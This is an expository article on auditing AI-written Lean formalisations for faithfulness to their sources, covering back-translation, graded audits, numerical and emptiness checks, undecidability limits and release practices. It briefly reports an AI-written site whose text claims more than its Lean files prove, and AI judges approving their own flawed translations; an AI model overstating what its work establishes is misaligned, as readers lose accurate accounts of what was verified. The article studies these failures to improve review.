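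A person can also check a back-translation, which requires knowing the mathematics but not Lean. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name that works this way, where volunteers' AI agents formalise mathematics together. Each project has a core consisting of the main theorem, its definitions and the important intermediate lemmas. For each statement in the core, an auditor agent receives the Lean code and the definitions it depends on, but not the source, and writes out the statement in ordinary mathematics, including every hypothesis. The person in charge of the project compares this with the source and must confirm each statement individually. A moderator reviews the project before it opens, and agents can then add any number of unaudited lemmas.

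One read-back comes from a project on an Erdős problem about products of numbers from n + 1 to M. The Lean theorem links the condition that some set A of these numbers has product n! to the condition that some set B of them has product M!/(n!)². The auditor agent pointed out that the statement doesn't require A and B to be complementary, although the theorem is called the "complement formulation". A mathematician can see that this is harmless. The product of all the numbers from n + 1 to M is M!/n!, so if A has product n!, the remaining numbers have product M!/(n!)², and the same argument works in reverse.

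EconCSLib, a Lean library of research papers in economics and computation, has a review page that shows the paper's statement, the Lean statement, a blind back-translation and an AI judge's verdict. The reviewer records whether the two statements match. Finding reviewers is difficult. In June 2026, the library covered 14 papers with 293 statements to check, and the AI judge had marked 290 of them as matches. People had recorded reviews of only ten, all from one paper, and were uncertain about two statements in that paper. The AI judge had marked all 17 of the paper's statements as matches.

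Garg (2026) concedes in *EconCSLib* that most intended users can't read Lean well enough to review a statement for its meaning. Garg, who co-wrote eight of the 14 papers, couldn't easily tell whether the library used the usual definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options.

### A graded audit, and a dispute with experts

The Fyan system, described in *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), grades each part of a statement instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict. A language model breaks the source into objects, hypotheses and claims, with a quotation for each, and ordinary code breaks the Lean statement into the same kinds of part. The model then pairs the parts and describes how they are related. If the source assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only x > 0, the second condition is left unpaired, which makes the omission visible.

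Code, not the model, turns this record into grades:

- 3: the same content and structure
- 2: a difference that is obviously harmless, such as notation
- 1: a real change, but one from which a proof could recover the original
- 0: a mismatch, or a comparison that nobody has justified

A statement's grade is the lowest grade of any of its parts. By default, Fyan accepts grades 2 and 3. A project can also accept grade 1, but it then needs a "bridge", which is a Lean proof that the statement implies a version closer to the source.

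Zhao and colleagues tested the audit on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled consistent with their source. The audit caught 131 of the 150 inconsistent statements, compared with 123 when the same model judged them directly. But it also rejected 39 of the consistent statements, compared with 8 for direct judging, and cost about twenty times as much.

Some of those rejections come from disagreements about the standard. One exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. (An operator is normal if it commutes with its adjoint, which generalises a matrix's conjugate transpose.) The Lean version adds that the space is finite-dimensional. Experts accepted it because the textbook assumes this throughout. Fyan rejected it because the exercise doesn't mention it, and Zhao and colleagues agree with Fyan.

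The experts' reading is better, because a formaliser who followed Fyan's rule would have to write a false theorem for a related exercise from the same set. That exercise states that a normal operator is self-adjoint (equal to its adjoint) exactly when all its eigenvalues are real, which is false in infinite dimensions. The operator that shifts a two-way infinite sequence by one place is normal and has no eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue condition holds trivially, but the operator isn't self-adjoint. It is better to give the auditor the book's standing assumptions along with the exercise.

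Zhao and colleagues also relabelled the statements by their stricter standard, which changed 56 from consistent to inconsistent. The audit caught 160 of the 206 statements now labelled inconsistent, and the direct judge caught 131. This comparison somewhat favours Fyan, because its rules encode the stricter standard, although the direct judge's instructions also included it.

Fyan can also fail to use a relevant fact it has recorded. An exercise about 2 × 2 real matrices uses "ideal" in the two-sided sense, meaning closed under multiplication from either side. Mathlib's `Ideal` is closed only under multiplication from the left. The audit's record contained this information, but nothing required the model to compare the two meanings, and the audit accepted the statement. A test lemma about the matrices whose second column is zero would have caught the mismatch, because they form a left ideal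 but not a two-sided one.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, do give their reviewers the source's standing assumptions. Their October 2026 pipeline formalises a large online reference work on mathematical functions, published by the US standards institute NIST, and applies three kinds of check:

1. **Meaning.** GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the source directly. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro back-translates the Lean code with all comments removed, and GPT-5.5 compares that translation with the source.
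2. **Numbers.** A program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, using an independent numerical library.
3. **Emptiness.** Once there is a proof, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, probably because the hypotheses contradict each other.

An agent corrects simple failures, such as a wrong sign, and the corrected statement goes through the checks again. Auditor agents sort through the remaining cases and send the difficult ones to a human expert with an analysis. Only a person can approve a statement that has failed a check, for example because the source has a misprint. With this method, the project had stated 1,326 of the reference work's 8,833 numbered formulas and verified 641.

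| Test set | Errors among accepted statements: all checks | GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: all checks | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks let through fewer errors but flag many more statements labelled correct. Some of those flags were justified, since experts who reviewed them found 61 defects among the graduate problems labelled correct. In 43 cases the fault was in the source. One problem included a bound on Taylor series that fails for the exponential function. Its Lean version translated the false bound faithfully, and only the numerical check detected the error.

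Mei and Douglas built the emptiness check because of a case about the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function from optics. The source lists the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because no zero can come first. If x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix, and some zeros lie arbitrarily close to the real axis, so their mirror images have arbitrarily small real parts. The back-translation check passed the Lean version, as did every other AI judge in the comparison.

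Changing "real part" to "absolute value" in the Lean code wouldn't have been enough. Each zero has the same absolute value as its mirror image, so a list of all the zeros can't be strictly increasing in absolute value. The source's formula describes only the zeros nearer the real axis, but this restriction is missing from its text, so a formaliser has to notice the omission to write the theorem correctly.

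### Can a machine do the whole review?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a mechanical check can't, even in principle, establish that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. Such a check can compare only formal objects, so somebody must first write a formal version of Q, called S′. But then you need to know whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the original problem again, and writing another formal version only repeats it. The regress stops when a person judges, without formal help, that some formal statement means what Q means. Kallel and El Louadi call this the grounding regress and derive it from Fetzer's 1988 argument.

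A bridge in Fyan proves that the accepted statement implies a version closer to the source, but someone or something still has to judge that version.

The argument shows that no formal derivation can certify a translation, but it doesn't rule out a model judging one. The second model in claimcheck compares two English texts, so it doesn't need a formal version of the requirement. Its verdict, like a person's, isn't a proof.

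A theorem by Bastounis and colleagues can be illustrated with an imaginary textbook that has a numbered list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in n and k other variables, where k is at least 9. For one polynomial p on the list, the book defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if m exists.

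No algorithm can decide for every polynomial on the list whether m exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem has shown that for any computer program there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding this for every program is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program halts on one given input. More complicated definitions of m give problems at every higher level of a standard hierarchy of undecidable problems. A translator that always either gave a faithful translation or correctly answered "this cannot be translated" would have to solve all of these problems.

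In practice, an AI system might not notice that there is a problem. For the polynomial x + y − n, a Lean definition could look like this:

```
noncomputable def m : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
```

`sInf` returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. This set is empty because x = n and y = 0 always add up to n. So m becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark about a number that the textbook never defined. Asking for a witness, a number that belongs to the set, would reveal the problem.

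The theorem applies only to a translator that must answer every case and never make a mistake. It doesn't apply to one that can reply "I don't know" or is occasionally wrong. A translator could also write "if such a number exists, then …" and leave the question open. Human translators can't settle every case either, since nobody has a general method for deciding whether m exists. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer people, and it doesn't show how often such ambiguities occur in real papers.

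Fallible checks can still remove most errors. In Mei and Douglas's test set, 289 of the 471 statements were wrong. The combined checks accepted 105 statements, and 5 of those were wrong. Experts make mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues rechecked the 150 statements that experts had labelled consistent and found 8 that weren't equivalent to the source. One of the 8 had hypotheses that were impossible to satisfy.

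### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent. But if both are the same model and misread a phrase in the same way, the second won't catch the first one's mistake. Garg raises this concern about EconCSLib, where the same AI system writes the Lean code, translates it back and judges whether the translation matches the original. The 290 matches it found out of 293 are therefore weak evidence that the Lean code has the intended meaning.

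Amster and colleagues found that using Gemini both to translate and to judge changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. This is reassuring about those two roles, but Gemini hadn't written the statements, so the test doesn't show whether a model notices its own misreadings. Using models from different companies isn't a complete solution, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic missed the fault in the Fresnel theorem.

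A larger failure came in spring 2026, when Meta announced a Lean library of 45,000 declarations based on 26 textbooks. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56% of one book's target statements had been formalised. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through that book's formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

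This problem affects examples and test lemmas less because Lean checks the answers. But a model that misunderstands convergence might test its wrong definition only on 5, 5, 5, … and a few theorems about sums, and every test would pass. It is safer for a person who knows the subject to choose the tests, which they can do in ordinary language without reading any Lean. An AI system can then translate each test into Lean and try to prove it, though the person should also check those short translations.

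## Documentation and release practices

A Lean project's author already knows much of what a reviewer has to work out, such as which theorem corresponds to which claim in the paper, or why the project defines its own version of a standard term. If the author writes this down, the reviewer can spend that time on the mathematics.

Documentation can overstate what a valid proof establishes. In November 2026, Artificial Wasteland, a personal site whose pages are written by an AI model, published an audit of the 26 Lean files behind its claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but AI agents that compared the site's text with the Lean statements found thirteen places where the text claimed more than the files prove.

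### A release checklist

The table below lists what a release should contain. Its example extends the small twin-prime project from earlier. Suppose that code accompanies a short note with three claims:

- **Theorem 1:** there are twin primes above 10.
- **Proposition 2:** if p and p + 2 are both prime and p is above 3, then p leaves remainder 2 on division by 3.
- **Conjecture 3:** there are infinitely many twin primes.

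| Item | Reviewer's question | Entry for the twin-prime note |
|---|---|---|
| Map from claims to theorems | Which Lean theorem proves this claim? | Theorem 1: `exists_twin`. Proposition 2 and Conjecture 3: none. |
| Local definitions, with reasons | Which definitions need reading, and why do they exist? | `Gap k p`: p and p + k are both prime. It allows any k because a sequel will need differences of 4 and 6. `Twin p`: the case k = 2. |
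| Departures from the source | Where do the text and the code differ? | The note calls both 11 and 13 twin primes, but `Twin` holds only for the smaller of a pair. The note finds the pair by listing primes, while the Lean proof starts from 11. |
| Pinned versions | Which software gives this result? | Lean 4.36.0, and the Mathlib version named in the project's manifest file. |
| Axiom list | What does the proof assume? | `exists_twin`: nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. |
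| Build requirements | What does it take to run the check? | A laptop with about 10 GB of free disk space, mostly for Mathlib. |
| Authorship and review | Who wrote and who read each part? | The note's author wrote the statement and definitions, and an AI model wrote the proof. An outside number theorist read the statement and definitions. Nobody read the proof. |
| What is not proved | Which claims still depend on the text alone? | Proposition 2 has only the note's written proof. Conjecture 3 has no proof. |

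If OpenAI's paper 194 had included a map from its claims to the Lean theorems, readers would have seen at once that the Lean file proves a corollary and not Lech's conjecture. The review entry should give a separate status for each part, because a specialist has to check the definitions, while Lean can check the proof without a human reader. OpenAI's August release instead gave all ten results the same status, "agent-reviewed".

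Authors are most likely to leave out the entry on departures, because they may not know there are any. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In one, an AI system only has to find some Lean proof of a given formal statement. In the other, it has to translate a whole text, including the definitions and, if the aim is to validate the written proofs, the arguments. An author who has done only the first should say so, since readers will otherwise assume the second.

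Palomar, a registry of Lean projects, requires a project's author to label how the project relates to each of its sources, using one of five labels: "formalizes", "adapts", "independently-proves", "background" or "other". Terence Tao announced the registry in *Palomar*, on the blog What's new, to help people who can't easily tell whether a Lean project proves what its authors claim. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code handles the pressure estimate differently from its source, so "adapts" would probably describe it better than "formalizes".

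Palomar's project template also has a metadata file with entries for authorship, automation, faithfulness and review. The entries for review status and the number of unfinished proofs start with invalid values, and a script rejects the file until the author replaces them. This prevents an author from leaving a plausible default in place by accident.

The template limits the challenge file to 1,000 lines. The file may import only Lean itself, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. OpenAI's 223-line statement about Connes's conjecture would fit. The proposed 10,000-line statement of the Hodge conjecture would fit only if somebody first moved most of its definitions into one of the permitted libraries. Reviewers would still have to read those definitions, which is presumably why Palomar prominently flags any challenge that imports Tau Ceti or CSLib.

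### Linking the text to the code

A list of theorem names isn't enough to navigate a large project, so many Lean projects have a blueprint, a written account of the mathematics that links each definition and lemma to its Lean counterpart and shows which results depend on which. Patrick Massot's original tool uses a LaTeX document separate from the code, so an author can change one and forget to update the other. Verso Blueprint, which de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) presents as the next generation, puts the Lean code inside the document, and Lean checks it whenever someone builds the document. This prevents the text from quoting code that no longer exists, but it doesn't show that the accompanying text describes the code correctly.

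Links have the same limit in much larger projects. The Stacks Project is an open reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, in which every result has a permanent tag. In November 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version with some 16 million lines, and according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the tags link every Lean declaration to the original text. A reader who doubts a declaration can find the passage it belongs to, but still has to compare the two. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research papers, shows the source and the Lean statement side by side, with a notice that a person still needs to verify that they match.

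Other tools show reviewers which parts of a project they can skip. Lean Atlas, which Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe, draws a project's dependency graph and automates the calculation from the twin-prime example: it follows the links from a theorem's statement and ignores those that come only from proofs. Yanahama and Sannai measured how many of a project's own declarations this leaves for a reviewer:

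| Theorem | Declarations it depends on | Left to review |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A theorem about Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A result about a digital signature scheme | 9 | 8 |

The count includes the theorem itself, so in the first row the theorem is the only declaration to read. The savings are small for the signature scheme because it consists mostly of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means. As Yanahama and Sannai point out, the figures measure the number of declarations, not the time needed to check them. Five difficult definitions can take longer to check than fifty easy ones.

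The proposed label "aligned Lean code" is for code whose statements and definitions a person has checked for meaning. Lean Atlas lets reviewers record their confidence in each declaration, which is more informative than one label for a whole project. A useful record would also include the reviewer's name, the source they compared the code with, and the version they read. The version matters because a later change to a definition can invalidate the review.

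### Automatic tests of the axiom list

An author can have Lean check the axiom list at every build:

```
theorem rem_zero (k : Nat) (hk : k % 2 == 0) : k % 2 = 0 := by
  exact beq_iff_eq.mp hk

/-- info: 'rem_zero' depends on axioms: [propext, Quot.sound] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms rem_zero
```

`#guard_msgs` compares the expected message in the comment with the message Lean prints, and the build fails if they differ. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies this check to all 56 declarations of a project. If an AI agent left a placeholder in any of their proofs, `sorryAx` would appear in the printed list of axioms and the build would fail.

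That project's theorems are about players who promise to cooperate. They also depend on an assumption that no axiom list would show, which is that an outside system reports the players' intentions truthfully. The author put this assumption in a single named structure and supplied one example that satisfies it, to show that it isn't contradictory, and one that doesn't, to show that it isn't trivially true.

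The theorem in the code above is, with the names changed, the one from Artificial Wasteland whose axiom list changes between Lean releases. By the site's measurements, the test would pass on Lean 4.35.0 and fail on 4.36.0. The symbol `==` stands for a comparison that a program can run to get true or false, while `=` stands for ordinary equality. To get from one to the other, the proof needs the fact that the comparison is correct for natural numbers, and Lean searches its library for a proof of it. The newer release no longer has the proof that the older one found, so Lean finds another, which uses `Classical.choice`. The theorem's meaning stays the same because its statement doesn't mention the fact or its proof.

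When Artificial Wasteland gave yet another library proof priority under Lean 4.36.0, the theorem depended on no axioms. In other tests, it had depended on two or three. These results come from one site, but anyone can repeat the comparison by running the file, which needs no library, under both releases. A proposal by Lean's developers on November 19 gives some support to the explanation, because it restores the priority of the shorter route. They proposed the change because the longer route made the search exceed a size limit.

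An exact test like this one suits an author who claims to have avoided `Classical.choice`. For everyone else it will raise false alarms, and a test that permits any of the three standard axioms is enough. `lake check` can't show whether a particular theorem depends on `Classical.choice`, because it prints every axiom used anywhere in the export, including in Lean's own basic files.

A new release can also break a proof outright. Two of the site's 26 files no longer compiled on Lean 4.36.0. The instructions for the first named an older release that still worked, so readers noticed nothing. The instructions for the second named no release, and anyone who followed them with the current Lean got three errors. Of the site's 25 sets of instructions, only the set for the first file named a release.

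Pinning a version keeps a proof checkable but doesn't ensure that other projects can build on it. A Lean project can use only one version of Mathlib at a time, so two projects pinned to different versions can't be combined until somebody updates one of them. Somebody has to keep updating the code for as long as people want to build on it.

### Who reads a definition before a library accepts it

Human reviewers read every contribution to Mathlib and consider generality and reuse as well as correctness. Replaced definitions and old theorem names are marked as deprecated, so that projects using them get a warning before they are removed. This process produces definitions that people trust, but AI systems can write far more than Mathlib's few reviewers can read.

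In the Tau Ceti project, mathematicians write and review roadmaps that set out what to formalise. AI agents write the code, and other AI agents review it using rules written by people, which include instructions to look for wrong translations and vacuous statements. The project's description calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". Its organisers hope to build trust in them by proving many further theorems about them and connecting them to other parts of mathematics. Like test lemmas, these theorems can expose a wrong definition, but they may miss the error if the agents that choose them share a misunderstanding with the agent that wrote the definition. The organisers are also working on tools to help people audit long chains of definitions.

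Lean Pool is an archive of 129 finished projects, totalling about 900,000 lines. It replaces human review with automatic style checks and a language model's judgement. Most projects are independent of each other, so a bad definition in one does little harm to the rest. According to Lean Pool's comparison with Palomar, Lean Pool maintains the projects it accepts, whereas Palomar is only a registry. Each Palomar entry refers to one fixed version of a project. According to Palomar, a successful check doesn't mean that the statement is faithful to its source or that anyone has peer-reviewed it.

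LeanFrontier is a library of machine-generated mathematics. A submission may not contain placeholders or depend on axioms outside a fixed list. If it passes the automatic checks and its author is on an approved list, it enters the library without human action. "Nobody reads the mathematics before it lands," according to LeanFrontier's guide for contributors. The risk is limited for a theorem stated entirely in Mathlib's terms, because the kernel has checked the proof and anyone who wants to use the theorem can read its statement. A submission with its own definitions is riskier, because a later author may build on them in the belief that somebody has checked them.

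### How fast to formalise

The supply of formal mathematics is growing much faster than the number of people who can review it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that new public code repositories mentioning Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about sixty a month in early 2024 to almost three thousand in September 2026. This is partly because AI agents now create them. Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days and has about 43 million lines, some 17 times as many as Mathlib.

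In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) argues for formalising results even faster, on the grounds that AI systems can check new results only against what has already been formalised, and that these foundations take the most work. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A Lean proof that assumed two results from number theory needed about 33,000 lines, while one without those assumptions needed 1.2 million.

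According to Asher, the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Erdős result and a theorem on sphere packing each contain their own version of the background mathematics, and these versions are incompatible. Asher therefore supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a public project to formalise all known mathematics in one library, with a single definition of each concept. Lichtman estimates that this would take 10 billion lines, nearly 800 times the length of the Fermat proof, which already takes five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine. Asher concedes that Lean would first need automated maintenance and builds spread over many machines.

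Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also want nearly all of mathematics formalised and expect AI to do much of the writing, but they worry about the hurry. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so in their view a formal proof of it is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics, and Claude's 13 million lines are probably of little use for that. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written proof of the sphere-packing theorem that a group of mathematicians was already formalising. The group tried to clean up the code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and started again with help from AI.

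Alonso's *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (2026) lists the ten principles that Avigad and colleagues propose. These include avoiding duplication, generalising theorems, reviewing additions in public, staying compatible with every version of Lean and Mathlib, and never accepting bad code with the intention of fixing it later. Avigad and colleagues still think that people could formalise most of mathematics within three years, so they don't expect the principles to cause a long delay.

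Both sides want an open library without duplicate definitions. With duplicates, somebody has to prove the definitions equivalent, and everyone who uses the library has to find out which one a theorem is about. They disagree about whether it is safe to produce a poor version first and improve it later.

The sphere-packing case suggests that it isn't, but that case is only one project, from February. Taylor reports that AI-written Lean code was extremely poor then and has improved dramatically since. But the definitions written by the agent that formalised Grothendieck's vanishing theorem hardly improved, even though it made nearly all the changes its reviewer asked for.

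Avigad and colleagues write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". Their own examples don't support this. The sphere-packing group went on to write a better version, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. They argue more convincingly that a student may lose interest in a careful formalisation once a company has announced a quick one. Tau Ceti addresses this by letting students register projects, and its organisers will delete material from the library if it interferes with one.

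Quick formalisations also have uses where the code can be ugly and short-lived, because nobody needs to build on it. Taylor uses them to check new theorems before publication, and to confirm one part of a long paper before starting on the next.

In a shared library, it makes sense to have people settle the definitions first, then let AI systems write proofs as fast as they can. Replacing a definition can break every statement and proof that mentions it. Anyone can replace a clumsy proof later without affecting the theorems that depend on it, because those theorems use only the statement it proves.

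Tau Ceti already has the kind of automated maintenance Asher calls for. A program regularly selects a recent version of Mathlib, and AI agents repair whatever no longer compiles. Most repairs are to proofs, where the kernel catches any mistake. But if an agent repairs a broken definition by changing its meaning, and the theorems about it still have proofs, the library will compile even though its documentation is now wrong.
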